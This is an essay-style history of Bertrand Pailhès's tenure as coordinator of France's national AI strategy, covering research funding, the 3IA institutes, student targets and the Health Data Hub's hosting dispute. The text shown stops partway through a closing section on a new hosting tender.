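# Bertrand Pailhès as coordinator of France's national AI strategy, 2018–2019

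## The coordinator's job and its limits

Bertrand Pailhès is a French engineer and civil servant who was the first national coordinator of AI for Humanity, the artificial intelligence (AI) strategy that President Emmanuel Macron announced on 29 March 2018. The first phase ran to 2022, with a promised 1.5 billion euros of public money. The coordinator was responsible for getting the ministries to carry out the strategy and for tracking what they did. Pailhès held the post until November 2019, when he left for the CNIL, France's data protection authority.

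Most of the evidence on how Pailhès saw his job comes from OPECST's *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d'intelligence artificielle* (2019), the transcript of a two-hour hearing on 26 September 2019 before the French parliament's office for evaluating scientific and technological choices. He was speaking less than two months before he left, to politicians who had helped to bring the strategy about. Little else of substance survives apart from some slides and a short newsletter editorial.

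### The report and the speech

In September 2017 Prime Minister Édouard Philippe asked Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, to work out what France should do about AI. Villani had six months and a team of seven. His report, delivered in March 2018, covered industrial data, research, jobs, ecology and ethics, and picked four sectors for the state to concentrate on: health, environment, transport, and defence and security (Villani, 2018).

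The Villani report calls for a coordinator in its pages on the state's own use of AI. This "high delegate" would work under the digital minister, who in turn answered to the prime minister. The delegate would run a network of contacts inside the ministries from day to day, act as the link between government and the private sector, and draw on the technical staff of DINSIC, the state's interministerial digital directorate. The model was the Office for AI that the British government had announced a few months before. In its English summary, the Villani mission also proposed a shared centre of about thirty specialists to support the coordinator.

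Macron took up the report within weeks. According to the French Ministry of the Economy's *France 2030* (2021), he presented his strategy at the Collège de France in Paris. Inria, the national research institute for computer science, says the speech closed a day of debates called "AI for Humanity". The French government's *2ème Comité interministériel de la transformation publique* (2018), a press kit from that October, lists his four priorities as support for the AI "ecosystem", open data, the launch of projects, and an ethical debate. *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), by France's public auditor, the Court of Accounts, instead gives the third priority as help for the economic sectors that AI would affect most. By 2019 the government had combined data and projects, leaving Pailhès three headings: talent, the spread of AI through the economy and the administration,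 and ethics.

Pailhès estimated that the 1.5 billion euros came to about 300 million a year. He called it the additional effort that went with the strategy, and compared it with a press estimate of 13.5 billion dollars over three years for the Chinese government. The Court of Accounts found that the money came mostly from existing instruments, through shifts within ministries' budgets and parts of general investment funds. Both descriptions can be true, since money the state already had can be newly assigned to AI. The arrangement let the government make announcements and start quickly, but, as the Court had already warned in 2023, it did not guarantee that the funding would last, and it made the spending hard to follow.

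### Pailhès and the dates

Pailhès had spent his career regulating telecoms and data. According to *Bertrand Pailhés*, a biography from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, he worked at the telecoms regulator ARCEP and in the CNIL's technology department before joining the staff of the digital economy minister Fleur Pellerin in 2013. Two years later he became chief of staff to Axelle Lemaire, the secretary of state for digital affairs. There he worked on the Digital Republic Act of 2016, a law on open data and online rights. CPDP, a data protection conference, credits him with leading its adoption. Lemaire had also started France IA, one of the earlier reports that Villani's team used as a starting point. Pailhès therefore knew ministries and ministers' offices well. He did not claim to be an AI researcher, and told the parliamentarians that he had scientific training but no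 doctorate in the subject.

It is unclear when Pailhès started. His IAPP biography gives July 2018. His old engineering school, Télécom Paris, reported on 25 September in *Mounir Mahjoubi nomme Bertrand Pailhès (diplômé Télécom et Mines)* (2018) that Mahjoubi, then secretary of state for digital affairs, had appointed him and attached him to DINSIC. The Court of Accounts says the first coordinator was in post from February 2018.

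A February 2018 start is hard to believe, because Villani had not yet submitted the report that asked for such a post and Macron had not yet announced a strategy to coordinate. At the September 2019 hearing, Pailhès said that he had arrived a little over a year earlier, which fits July 2018 (fourteen months) much better than February (nineteen). He also said that he had been updating his tracking table since Villani's report came out in the second quarter of 2018, which suggests an earlier start. But the report came out in March, so he was speaking loosely. He probably began in July, and the news got out in September.

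The end of his tenure is better documented than the start. He joined the CNIL in November 2019 as director of technology and innovation, a post in which Michel Combot succeeded him in October 2024 (CNIL, 2024). The prime minister's office announced the next coordinator in *Nomination de M. Renaud Vedel comme Coordinateur national pour l'intelligence artificielle* (Hôtel de Matignon, 2020), dated 9 March. Nobody appears to have stood in during the roughly four months between. The research programme's newsletter for October 2019 (Inria, 2019) lists Pailhès on its editorial board as national coordinator, while the December issue (Inria, 2019) lists only "the national coordination of the AI plan" in his place. Someone may have filled the post without an announcement, but neither the newsletter nor the prime minister's office names an interim coordinator.

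### A table of sixty lines

Pailhès told OPECST that the government's work on AI fell into five fields: research, the economy, health, the armed forces and public administration. Each ministry concerned had a team of five to ten people to carry out its part of the plan. His job was to keep these teams working as one community, check that the ministries did what the government had announced, and help with subjects that needed longer preparation. Once a ministry had launched something, he gave it considerable freedom and mainly checked that ministries did not contradict one another.

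Pailhès himself handled the subjects that no ministry was responsible for, which he called "orphans." The main one was ethics ("There is no ministry of ethics in France," he said). Another was tracking the strategy as a whole.

Pailhès tracked the strategy's progress in a spreadsheet. Villani, who was at the hearing, said his report had turned into a big Excel table of some sixty lines, with the appropriate colours. In September 2019 it showed uneven progress. The ministries had launched every action on research but were still at the stage of diagnosis on continuing training and jobs. Pailhès said the state had no major instrument for spreading AI through ordinary businesses.

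Pailhès also used his position to hold the ministries to Villani's four sectors: health, environment, transport and defence. When a ministry designed a new funding scheme, part of his job was to see that it kept to them. He gave the example of a call for projects on data sharing from the DGE, the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise. He added that this did not mean nothing was happening in other sectors, such as finance. Villani remarked that finance needed less prodding from the state, and Pailhès answered that he had read and applied the report that way, putting the effort where government support was needed most.

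Pailhès distinguished two levels of evaluation. The first, which a table like this covers, is checking whether someone has defined an action, launched it and taken charge of it. The second is measuring its effect. Calls for research projects, for example, were meant to help build one of the best research environments in the world and attract talented people to it. Such effects are hard to measure because they depend only partly on what a government does. He and his colleagues had built some indicators for research, where publications are fairly easy to track, but they could not yet say whether France ranked fifth or eighth in the world. For the rest, he planned to rely on the OECD and on AI Watch, the European Commission's monitoring scheme, and saw no sense in a separate French system.

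He had a further aim, which he described as one of his first on arriving. AI had gone out of fashion before: it had disappointed people, funders had cut their investment, and researchers had stopped admitting that they worked on it. That could happen again, and political priorities could change too. The strategy had the president's personal backing, which is a strength for as long as the president is interested. So Pailhès wanted a policy that officials would go on carrying out whatever ministers' private offices happened to be busy with. (He had run one of those offices himself.)

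Pailhès said he did not want "an enormous administrative machine for producing reporting". Some parts of the administration started AI work because it looked useful, without telling him or without considering the Villani report. For instance, he did not follow what the customs service did with its data. He seems to have been content with this, and concluded only that total spending might be higher than his figures.

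### Other people's budgets

DINSIC's *Intelligence artificielle*, a set of slides that Pailhès presented in 2019, divides the planned 1.5 billion euros into 44% for research and training, 27% for the armed forces, 19% for industry and 10% for transforming public administration, including health.

Pailhès had authority over almost none of this. According to the Court of Accounts, Inria steered the research strand, the armed forces ministry steered defence, and the DGE steered industry. DINSIC, where Pailhès sat, led only the smallest strand, public administration, while other bodies led on the remaining 90% of the money. He chaired the steering committee, where these bodies met with nine ministries and the government's investment secretariat. He could ask, remind and warn the other bodies, but he did not control their budgets.

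The clearest example is defence, where Pailhès reported to parliament accurately enough, but as an informed observer. He put defence's share at around 400 million euros for 2018–2022, and tied it to the 100 million a year that the government had announced under the military programming law for 2019–2025. The figure was a minimum and covered only investment, not the growth in staff. The ministry had its own AI task force, which published a roadmap of some thirty pages in the month of the hearing, and its own coordination cell. According to Inria's October newsletter, the Defence Innovation Agency had put Michaël Krajecki in charge of the cell, which would have about ten experts by 2020, and the ministry was to recruit 200 AI specialists by 2023. When none of the new interdisciplinary research institutes (the 3IA institutes) chose defence as a theme, the ministry itself looked for partners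 elsewhere, at Saclay for example, to support research posts of its own.

He also acknowledged other limits to his knowledge and authority. He warned the parliamentarians that the ministries had not always told him about their latest developments. When they asked whether there would be a second round of 3IA institutes, he said he thought not and referred them to the research ministry. He described his part in choosing researchers for grants as very minor, and he could not give a figure for total public and private investment in AI in France. School curricula were the responsibility of a council that was partly independent of the education ministry and even more independent of him. He had renamed the strategy "IA pour l'Humanité", in keeping with the law on the use of French, but the ministries continued to use the English logo.

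### What the auditors found

Six years later the Court of Accounts described the steering of the first phase as complex. It counted more than twenty bodies directly involved, whose roles were not always spelled out. The coordinator had a very small team, essentially one deputy. That team was far smaller than the group of thirty specialists in the Villani mission's summary, and smaller than any of the ministry teams Pailhès described.

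The Court also compared what the state had planned to spend ("programmed") with what it had legally bound itself to pay ("committed").

| Strand | Planned share on Pailhès's slides | Programmed (million euros) | Committed (million euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 44%, with training | 445 | 588 |
| Higher education below doctoral level | under research | 128 | 0 |
| Defence and security | 27% | 410 | 366 |
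| Economy | 19% | 390 | 114 |
| Public administration and data | 10% | 154 | 204 |
| Total | 1.5 billion euros | 1,527 | 1,272 |

The state thus committed about five euros for every six programmed. The slides and the audit give the same figures for defence and public administration. For the other strands, the Court's figure is lower for research and training combined (about 37%) and higher for the economy (26%), presumably because a few schemes were classified differently. Pailhès had guessed that spending would overshoot. Total spending did not, but spending on public administration did, and he had already noticed that projects there were running ahead of the plan.

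All of these figures are uncertain. The Court calls the committed amounts approximations and says the administrations in charge had the greatest difficulty reconstructing coherent numbers. The hardest part was deciding how much of a general fund counted as AI spending. The Court could not establish a reliable figure for private money, which the government had also advertised.

The coordinator did not want an elaborate reporting system, but he was mostly not to blame for this. The Court's criticism on money is directed at the administrations responsible for tracking the budget, and a coordinator with one deputy could hardly have done their accounts. The funding was also scattered across existing programmes from the start. But because his approach did not require anyone to report to him, the tracking could last only as long as the person who kept the table stayed in the job.

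The Court found in 2023 that steering had weakened over time, and that officials had gradually stopped following the indicators of implementation without replacing them with other measures. It does not date the change or blame any one coordinator. It recommended a shared set of objectives and priority indicators, which the government acted on only in 2024. The second level of evaluation, which Pailhès was still building when he left, was therefore never fully established during the first phase, and the first level lapsed as well. His hope that the policy would last was only partly fulfilled, because the actions continued but the record-keeping did not. The national research agency, for example, published the results of a call for AI research chairs in December 2019, while his post was vacant.

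### The move to the economy ministry

When Vedel took over in March 2020, the post moved from the prime minister's services to the DGE. The Court of Accounts says this was because of the stakes for industry and for the spread of AI through the economy. The move fits what Pailhès had said six months earlier, that business uptake was the area where the state had no major instrument. The DGE had also prepared the economic part of the strategy, which ministers presented in July 2019.

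Vedel was a senior official who had coordinated AI at the interior ministry, and Hôtel de Matignon gave him the same interministerial mission as Pailhès. But he worked from inside the economy ministry, one of the ministries he was supposed to coordinate, whereas Pailhès had worked from a directorate that answered to the prime minister. Villani had also wanted the post close to the prime minister. The post stayed at the economy ministry, which advertised for a successor in September 2022, according to ActuIA's *Renaud Vedel*. The French government (2023) named Guillaume Avrin, an engineer who had run AI testing at the national metrology laboratory, the following January.

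The coordinator moved into the DGE's building because of the strategy's economy strand, but the first phase's accounts show no benefit to the DGE from the move. The strand ended with 114 million euros committed out of 390 million programmed, the largest shortfall of any strand.

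## Research funding, the 3IA institutes and the supply of students

In research, unlike in industry, the state committed more money than it had planned. Research was the largest part of the strategy, but Pailhès did not run it. Inria coordinated the programme through Bertrand Braunschweig, director of its Saclay centre. The national research agency (ANR) organised the calls for projects and paid the grants.

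### Choosing four institutes

The main measure was the network of interdisciplinary AI institutes (3IA). The Villani report had asked for research centres under a single label that could compete worldwide, train researchers and engineers, and work closely enough with companies to turn ideas into products quickly. According to Université Côte d'Azur's *Premier bilan du réseau des 3IA* (2021), the institutes' joint press kit, the ANR opened its call in July 2018 and an international jury examined the applications. In April 2019 the programme's steering committee announced four winners: MIAI in Grenoble, 3IA Côte d'Azur in Nice, PRAIRIE in Paris and ANITI in Toulouse.

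Each application included a list of proposed chairs, which are multi-year grants for named researchers with set research programmes. Pailhès told OPECST that the jury, about a dozen senior AI researchers, had judged both the institutes' overall plans and the chairs within them. After the four sites had won, some of the chairs went through another review, partly within the institutes. The final list came out of discussions between the jury, the project leaders, the ANR, Inria and the research ministry. Pailhès said his own part in the process was very minor.

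The numbers moved after he spoke, as a later count by the Court of Accounts makes clear.

| Chairs | Pailhès, September 2019 | Court of Accounts, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| PRAIRIE (Paris) | about 40 | 48 |
| 3IA Côte d'Azur (Nice) | about 30 | 47 |
| MIAI (Grenoble) | about 30 | 31 |
| ANITI (Toulouse) | about 30 | 24 |
| All four institutes | 120 to 130 | 150 |
| Outside the institutes | about 40 | 43 |

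He added his figures up to about 160 chairs, while his slides promised nearly 200. The slides turned out to be closer.

The institutes started slowly, signing their funding agreements only in the summer of 2020. The Court dates their effective start to 2021, more than two years after the call and with the first phase due to end in 2022. That date may be a little harsh, since Université Côte d'Azur lists a joint robotics workshop in October 2019 and a summer school that has run every year since 2019. The Court worried that, because the jury had picked detailed projects in a fast-changing field, some of their research directions might be out of date by the time the money arrived. The auditors also thought the four years of funding too short compared with that of similar German centres.

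### What a chair could pay for

A chair was worth between 250,000 and 1 million euros per researcher. Pailhès acknowledged that this was less than a European Research Council grant, and far less than the 5 to 20 million euros that the biggest names in AI could get in the United States or even Canada.

This mattered because one of the strategy's priorities was to attract such people. Pailhès cited an estimate that only 22,000 people with doctorates worldwide could work on AI in 2017. They moved easily, and most were in California, China, New York and London. He used the chairs as an example of how officials sometimes work out their objective only when they turn it into a call for projects. He said the money was good for strengthening French research but not enough to attract stars. A grant of this size can help a researcher who already has a post in France to build a team, but it seems unlikely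 to bring many people back from California.

The institutes mostly did not attract researchers from abroad. About twelve of their 150 chairs (8%) were international. The Court found that foreign recruitment had fallen short of its ambitions, and reported that some of those involved blamed uncompetitive salaries and a lack of help with settling in. The institutes' press kit does mention prestigious foreign recruits, and a dozen good researchers can make a great difference to a laboratory. But the programme Pailhès described in 2019 was mainly meant to retain researchers, as he seems to have known.

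### Doctorates and a supercomputer

The plan was to double the number of AI PhDs in France from 250 to 500 a year. Pailhès thought this was easy to track because it had a dedicated call and involved only a few hundred people.

The later figures do not show whether France reached the target of 500, because none of them counts doctorates awarded. The Court counted about 300 doctoral contracts and about a hundred industrial theses, in which the student works on a research problem with a company. Over four years, that would be 100 extra doctoral students a year, well under half of the 250 that the target required. Inria estimated that the institutes had funded nearly 500 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in four years. Adding all of them would bring the figure to about 225 a year, but this counts postdocs as students and may count some people twice.

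The supercomputer is the easiest success to verify. In September 2019 Pailhès said that Jean Zay, the machine the state was buying for a computing centre of the CNRS, the national centre for scientific research, had finished its tests and was about to enter service. Its initial capacity was 16 petaflop/s, or 16 million billion calculations a second, much less than the 200 of the American machine Summit and also below Swiss and Italian machines. Three extensions brought it to 37 petaflop/s by June 2022. The Court notes that after each extension, researchers asked for more computing time than the machine could offer. A later extension raised the capacity to 126 petaflop/s.

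Researchers who publish their work openly can use Jean Zay free of charge, with help from a team of engineers. The Court thinks this combination helped to inspire the European Commission's later "AI Factories". Yann LeCun, the French computer scientist who founded Facebook's AI research laboratory, also praised the machine. GENCI, the public company that owns the national supercomputers, cites his February 2026 remark that France had had a computing cluster for AI research since 2019 in *2025, année charnière pour l'Intelligence artificielle au service de la science*. GENCI has an obvious interest in quoting him, but the queues for the machine also suggest that researchers value it.

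The Court calls BigScience, a project that produced the language model Bloom, a scientific success, and says Bloom performed similarly to OpenAI's GPT-3. But nobody brought together the companies and money needed to turn it into a product like ChatGPT.

### The rejection of Paris-Saclay

Jean Zay stands on the campus of Paris-Saclay, the large science university south of the capital. The jury had turned down Saclay's bid for an institute, which drew considerable comment at the time. At the hearing, Villani pointed out that Saclay was internationally known as one of the best AI centres in France, and asked whether its status might change.

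Pailhès replied, without criticising the jury, that Saclay already had DATAIA, an AI institute funded under an earlier scheme, and that the four new institutes were meant as flagships within a wider network. In the Paris region, he wanted PRAIRIE, the Sorbonne's AI centre SCAI and the Saclay laboratories to work as one group. Saclay and Nancy had also chosen to build up AI centres with their own money. He did not expect a second round of institutes.

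This was a reasonable defence of the network, but it did not explain why one of the strongest sites should be outside the flagship. The Court later blamed the jury's method, saying it had looked more at the merits of the projects on paper than at the structural strengths of the universities behind them. A private investment fund, it said, would have looked harder at the applicants. The jury's approach may have led it to exclude major universities such as Paris-Saclay.

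The auditors have the better argument on this point. Besides carrying out a project, the institutes had to organise research, teaching and work with companies across a whole region for years, and the strength of the host matters a lot for that. The jury's position still has some merit, because a strong university can submit a weak project, and there is little point in holding a competition if reputation and size decide it.

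The damage to Saclay was limited. Pailhès had mentioned a further call for about forty chairs outside the institutes, and the 43 that resulted went largely to groups such as DATAIA, SCAI and Hi! PARIS, a centre run by the Institut Polytechnique de Paris and the business school HEC. His wider network therefore received some of the strategy's money, but through grants to individual researchers, and the Court warned that a series of separate calls for short-term grants tends to fragment research.

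### Google, Facebook and DeepMind in Paris

In March 2018 the government highlighted foreign companies' decisions to open or expand AI laboratories in France. Pailhès's slides name Google, DeepMind, Facebook, Fujitsu, IBM, Naver and Samsung. Many academics were less pleased. Pailhès told OPECST that these firms had poached many French researchers, and that the announcements might have made the government look as if it were sawing off the branch it was sitting on.

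He answered that the researchers would otherwise leave for California, New York or London. If the companies hired them in Paris, they would stay in France, and in five years they might start a company, return to public research or teach. He also said that the government had always mainly sought to support public research and had never counted on Google or DeepMind to do the job.

The argument depends on what the researchers would have done without a Paris laboratory to join. France gained when a laboratory hired somebody who was about to move to London, but universities lost the researchers who would otherwise have stayed with them, at least for some years. Pailhès had no figures on either group. He had the impression that the "haemorrhage", as Villani called it, was less severe than in March 2018, partly because the new laboratories could not grow for ever. He conceded that high salaries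 still drew many students and that some went abroad.

The government had also tried to ease the choice between public and private research. A provision of the PACTE law, a broad law on business growth, let public researchers work part of their time for a private employer. Villani gave the example of someone who divides the week between a university post and a large technology company's laboratory, with up to half their time for the company. Some academics saw this as unfair to colleagues, while others saw it as a practical way to avoid losing people altogether. Villani asked whether anyone had used the provision and whether it had slowed the departures. Pailhès had no estimate yet, but offered to pass the question on and answer within weeks if he could.

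Later evidence partly supports his position. By 2025, according to the Court, France hosted more research and decision centres of the world's leading AI companies than any other European country, and Facebook's French subsidiary was among the companies co-funding the successor to the Paris institute. But corporate funding does not return the researchers that companies have hired from universities, and the Court also found that private-sector pay remained a serious problem for academic careers in AI.

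### Students nobody could count

The clearest difficulty Pailhès admitted was with students. The Villani report had called for tripling or quadrupling the number studying AI, but the strategy aimed only to double it. Villani told the hearing that he had seen early on how hard this would be, because the government had no effective way of making universities change their courses.

Pailhès had one encouraging figure, the number of master's programmes in AI, which had risen from about eighteen in 2015 to thirty-five in 2018. Student demand was also strong. He had heard at ENSTA Paris, an engineering school, that every student chose the data and AI option in the final year, and that it was becoming hard to fill courses on energy or water. But nearly all of the growth in programmes came before the strategy could have had any effect. Pailhès more or less said that students, universities and employers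 had produced it by themselves.

The number of programmes did not show how many students were being trained, since a new master's might take fifteen people or a hundred. Pailhès said that the government could not count how many students specialised in AI each year, or how many medical students had learned something about it. Even counting them was difficult because universities are autonomous. He could not say whether the growth was enough to meet companies' needs. He called the subject one of his priorities, but the work was still at the stage of deciding how to count students and what to do.

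Pailhès suggested that shorter technical diplomas could train the people companies would need to clean and organise data. He thought someone with a master's in physics, mechanics or chemistry could learn to use machine learning in six months to a year. He was also interested in Elements of AI, a Finnish course. In schools, a compulsory computing course for pupils of about fifteen and a new specialist option for the following two years left room for some AI. These ideas did not amount to a plan to double student numbers, and Villani ended the hearing by remarking that the government tracked its money and institutions well but lacked figures on people.

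The state never committed any of the 128 million euros planned for higher education below doctoral level. The Court found that the government had not carried out this part of the strategy, although the institutes did some teaching, which was not their priority. The state also cancelled a separate 77-million-euro research programme on digital technology and education, after more than two years of preparation and a public announcement by the prime minister.

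Some of the institutes nevertheless reported large increases. According to Université Côte d'Azur, Grenoble had already passed its target of doubling its AI graduates from 700 in 2018 to 1,400 in 2022. Toulouse had nearly 3,400 students learning AI, up 70% in two years, and Nice reported a rise of 33%. These figures come from the institutes themselves, via a press kit, and do not all measure the same thing (Grenoble counted graduates, while Toulouse counted everyone in training). They suggest that doubling was possible where an institute had people and money to work on it, but they do not show whether it happened nationally.

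### Why the research totals disagree

Pailhès put research funding at about 700 million euros when he went through the whole budget, and at 665 million when he discussed the "talent" part of the strategy. He said the institutes' private partners would bring the total to a little over a billion. The Court found only 445 million programmed for research, or 573 million with higher education included.

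Part of the gap comes from how the spending was categorized. His talent heading covered training and attracting people as well as research, so 573 million is the fairer comparison, which leaves about 90 million unexplained. He also left out most of the ANR's ordinary grants, although a growing share of them went to AI. A slightly different definition of "AI research" would give a different total, and the private share of his billion is even more doubtful.

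The state ultimately committed 588 million euros to research, 143 million more than programmed. Much of the extra money probably did not go to the institutes and chairs. The Court reports that two groups of applied research institutes spent about 160 million on work with companies, four times the 2018 forecast. If the auditors included all of that spending in the research strand, it accounts for about 120 million of the excess.

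On the whole, the Court judged research the most successful part of the first phase. It thought the priority given to research had kept France from falling behind, and that the institutes had begun to structure a field that French universities had not treated as a separate discipline. Inria estimated that the network had brought together more than 500 researchers and trained more than 13,000 people a year.

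### From institutes to AI clusters

The institutes had four-year grants, which left their long-term future uncertain. In 2023 the member of parliament Philippe Pradal asked the research minister, in *Modèle économique 3IA Côte d'Azur*, what would happen to the institute in Nice. The government responded with a new label, "AI cluster", for centres that would combine research with teaching at every level.

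The ANR's *IA Cluster*, the agency's record of the selection, shows that the process was long. The call opened in June 2023. The four existing institutes had a separate round with no preliminary selection, and all four succeeded, two of them after revising their plans. Other universities sent sixteen letters of intent. Eight submitted full applications, and five succeeded. The state then cut the budget from 500 million euros to 360 million (the Court gives the starting figure as 450 million) and the length of the projects from seven years to five, so everyone had to revise again. The news agency AEF info reported the nine winners in May 2024, and the prime minister signed the decision that November.

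Two changes are relevant to the arguments of 2019. The new criteria began with the applicants' critical mass and their support from research organisations, which is close to what the Court found missing in the first competition. This time Paris-Saclay was among the winners. The national coordinator's office also now sat on the committee that screened the letters of intent and checked most of the revised plans, a larger role in selection than Pailhès had described for himself.

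The state awarded most of the money to Paris and Grenoble, with 75 million euros for PRAIRIE's successor and 70 million each for Grenoble and Hi! PARIS. Saclay was awarded 20 million, the same as the former flagships in Toulouse and Nice. Private partners promised more than the state had required. By the end of June 2025, the state had paid out 61 million of the 360 million.

Teaching finally had a numerical target, which was for the nine clusters to train about 101,600 people a year by 2030, up from 39,200 in 2023. The 2023 figure includes 2,200 at doctoral level, so it must use a much broader definition of AI training than the 250 PhDs a year that Pailhès started from. The Court doubted that the teaching would last, because the grants pay mostly for temporary staff and lasting courses need permanent lecturers. A 40-million-euro scheme for chairs tied to permanent posts might have helped,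 but the government postponed it to the strategy's third phase.

In April 2026, CNRS listed the clusters among the strategy's research tools, alongside the engineers' network and the doctoral programmes (CNRS, 2026). It said that most beneficiaries worked in laboratories it shared with its partners. The ANR's evaluation plan scheduled the first measurement of the clusters' results for the same year.

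## Health data and AI in public administration

Pailhès's directorate, DINSIC, led the strand on public administration and data. Most of the strand's money went to the Health Data Hub, a national platform for medical data, and a call for AI projects in government departments. Each received about 80 million euros.

### What the Health Data Hub was for

The French state pays for most health care through public insurance, so it holds administrative and clinical data on the whole population. Researchers had trouble accessing these data and lacked the computing tools to work with them, according to the Health Data Hub's *Présentation de l’étude de réversibilité* (2019), slides from the team building the platform. The team also worried that other countries were taking the lead in innovations France could have produced, as had happened with the first algorithms for medical imaging.

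The Hub was supposed to give researchers, health professionals and companies a single place to apply for access to health data. Macron had announced it as part of the AI strategy, but Pailhès told OPECST that its scope was broader than AI. Some users would train AI systems on the data, while others would use ordinary statistics.

He said the government was trying to remove cultural, technical and organisational barriers. He cited the three years it took to specify such a platform as an example of a technical barrier. His organisational complaint was that every project had to pass through local and institutional committees, so in the end the project did not happen.

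### Pilots before rules

To get around this, the government started with projects and planned to use that experience to work out what the rules had to cover. Pailhès admitted that this approach was not traditional, but he thought the urgency justified it. The health ministry's statistics directorate ran the preparation. A planning report came out in October 2018, and six pilot projects were selected in April 2019, involving the medical research institute INSERM and the Paris public hospitals, among others. By September a team was building a prototype on which the pilots could run.

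Pailhès's favorite pilot came from VIDAL, a drug information publisher whose software warns doctors when two medicines may interact badly. VIDAL wanted to query the national health insurance records to find out when these combinations had actually caused problems, and then perhaps adjust the warnings to match the risk. The project is a good example of what the Health Data Hub could offer, because no single hospital sees enough patients to answer this question for rare combinations.

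Villani was less comfortable with leaving the rules until later. He had fought in the National Assembly over the Hub's legal status, and he reminded Pailhès that people had repeatedly warned the government to move quickly and flexibly. But he also wanted a doctrine on who would contribute data, what users would pay for access, and how the state would regulate them. Macron had promised to "open" health data, and Villani said this meant little until somebody defined the terms.

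The two men agreed about speed, so they disagreed mainly about the order of the steps. Pilots are useful for learning which data researchers need or how long an application takes, but they are poorly suited to choosing a host, because that choice turned out to be one that could block the whole platform if the state got it wrong.

Sources also differ on when the Hub was created. The Court of Accounts says that the state set it up in July 2019 as a public interest group, a legal form in which public and private partners run something together. But on 26 September Pailhès said that this would happen in the coming weeks. The Plateforme des données de santé (2026), as the Hub is now called, traces its creation to a law of 24 July 2019. The Court is probably using the date of that law, whereas Pailhès meant the practical step of bringing the partners together and starting the organisation. He was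 well placed to know that this had not happened yet.

### Hosting "under public control"

At the hearing, Senator Stéphane Piednoir asked whether the public would accept the large-scale use of personal data. He said that French people had objected even to smart electricity meters and that health data were far more sensitive. Pailhès made a general argument about regulation and assured him that the Hub would have its own rules and publicly controlled hosting, with the state in charge of all infrastructure and access.

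By then the state had already chosen Microsoft to host the Health Data Hub. The Hub team's slides show that it finished comparing hosts in February 2019 and selected Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The team had looked at eleven options and wanted a host with the French certification for health data, graphics processors for machine learning, and a contract that the state could use immediately. OVH, the largest French candidate, had no graphics processors in its certified environment and no existing contract. Amazon and Google lacked the certification. The government could use Azure through an existing contract, so it held no tender.

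The team then studied a later move to OVH. Building the platform there would cost 2.2 million euros and take twelve months, against 0.9 million euros and six months on Azure. Running it would cost about 275,000 euros less every half-year on average, so the extra building cost would be recovered in roughly the fifth half-year. But the team expected a worse service. OVH offered fewer ready-made tools, so engineers would have to combine products from many suppliers, which would make security harder to manage.

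The difference in building costs was 1.3 million euros in an 80-million-euro project. The six months and the quality of the service mattered more, and on those grounds Azure was a defensible choice in 2019. The weakness was that the criteria covered certification, technical performance, cost and speed, but not whether American law might give American authorities access to the data.

Pailhès's assurance is hard to reconcile with this choice, because a state that rents Microsoft's servers does not control all of the infrastructure. He may have meant that the state would decide who could use the data and on what conditions, which it could do on rented servers. The data were also pseudonymised (stripped of names and other direct identifiers), and the team had avoided proprietary formats so that it could move the data later. Pailhès may not have known the details, since ministries did not always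 keep him informed. The Hub's team had held workshops with DINSIC, but its slides do not record who attended. Nobody at the hearing asked him about the Microsoft contract.

### Three circles

Pailhès was sceptical of a "sovereign cloud" run by a single French company. The government was preparing a cloud policy for the administration with three circles. The state would fully control the first, for its most critical data and computing. The second would be a hybrid. In the third, administrations could buy standard commercial services to get the latest technology.

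He objected to a single national provider partly because many companies were competing and the government could not force businesses to choose a French one. He also said that OVH was twenty times smaller than Amazon's cloud business and that both were growing by about 30% a year, so OVH would still be twenty times smaller in ten years. He thought OVH was mainly good at infrastructure (the machines themselves), whereas AI developers needed the software layer on top, where Microsoft, Google and Amazon were ahead. The Hub reached a similar conclusion in its own comparison, dated the same month.

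Pailhès wanted the state to invest in a few areas where control mattered, and to let European companies build up their capacity by supplying them. He named the state itself, health, the armed forces and perhaps some critical industrial uses. This policy seems sensible, but the Health Data Hub, the largest health data project in the strategy, went to an American supplier.

### The dispute over Microsoft

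Azure was chosen while Pailhès was coordinator, but the public dispute over that choice, the court case, the missed deadlines and the eventual change of host all came after he had left for the CNIL.

Because of the Covid epidemic, the government opened the platform early, in April 2020, with a limited range of data. The dispute reached the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which observed in an order of 13 October 2020 that the data could not lawfully leave the European Union, and that nobody could completely rule out a request for access from American intelligence services. This risk called for special precautions under the CNIL's supervision.

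Cédric O, the minister for digital affairs, had already told senators on 8 October that the government was working on a move to a French or European host. The deputy Philippe Latombe later reminded the health minister of this in *Appel d'offres pour nouvel hébergeur du HDH*. By the end of the year the government had promised to move within two years, though another deputy's question to the Assemblée nationale gives the health minister's deadline as eighteen months. The government missed both deadlines.

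In January 2022 the state stopped seeking the CNIL's permission for the Hub to hold a copy of the main national health databases, because it expected a refusal. This was a serious setback, because the copy included the health insurance records that made a project like VIDAL's possible. Without it, the national health insurance fund had to keep preparing data for researchers itself, with no extra resources. Pailhès had wanted to free researchers from committees, but they now faced different ones, because each project also needed approval from the CNIL and a scientific and ethical committee. The Court found that the whole process could take more than six months.

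Pailhès was the CNIL's director of technology and innovation throughout this period. In January 2023 the CNIL added a five-person AI department to his directorate, but its announcement does not mention the Hub (CNIL, 2023). There is no evidence that he was personally involved in the CNIL's decisions about the Hub. In December 2023, according to the same deputy's question, the CNIL accepted Microsoft as a host for health insurance data. The main copy still did not move to the Hub, and a member of the government later told the Assemblée nationale that this was because the platform had no sufficiently secure host.

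The Court's auditors criticized the debate for staying fixed on sovereign hosting without properly weighing the risks against what AI research on the data could do for patients and the economy. They also said nobody had compared the Hub with other sensitive data already on foreign clouds. The complaint is fair, since delaying medical research also harms people, even if they can't be identified. But the Hub also needed hospitals and patients to trust it. A government-commissioned review led by Jérôme Marchand-Arvier concluded in December 2023 that the sector lacked trust and cooperation, and that the government had to settle the hosting question first. Because the state had promised to leave Microsoft, staying was unlikely to restore trust.

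### Scaleway

In July 2025 the government announced a tender for sovereign hosting of the main copy, to open in summer 2026. ActuIA's *AI and Health Data* linked the move to a 2024 law that requires operators handling sensitive data to use clouds protected from access by non-European countries.

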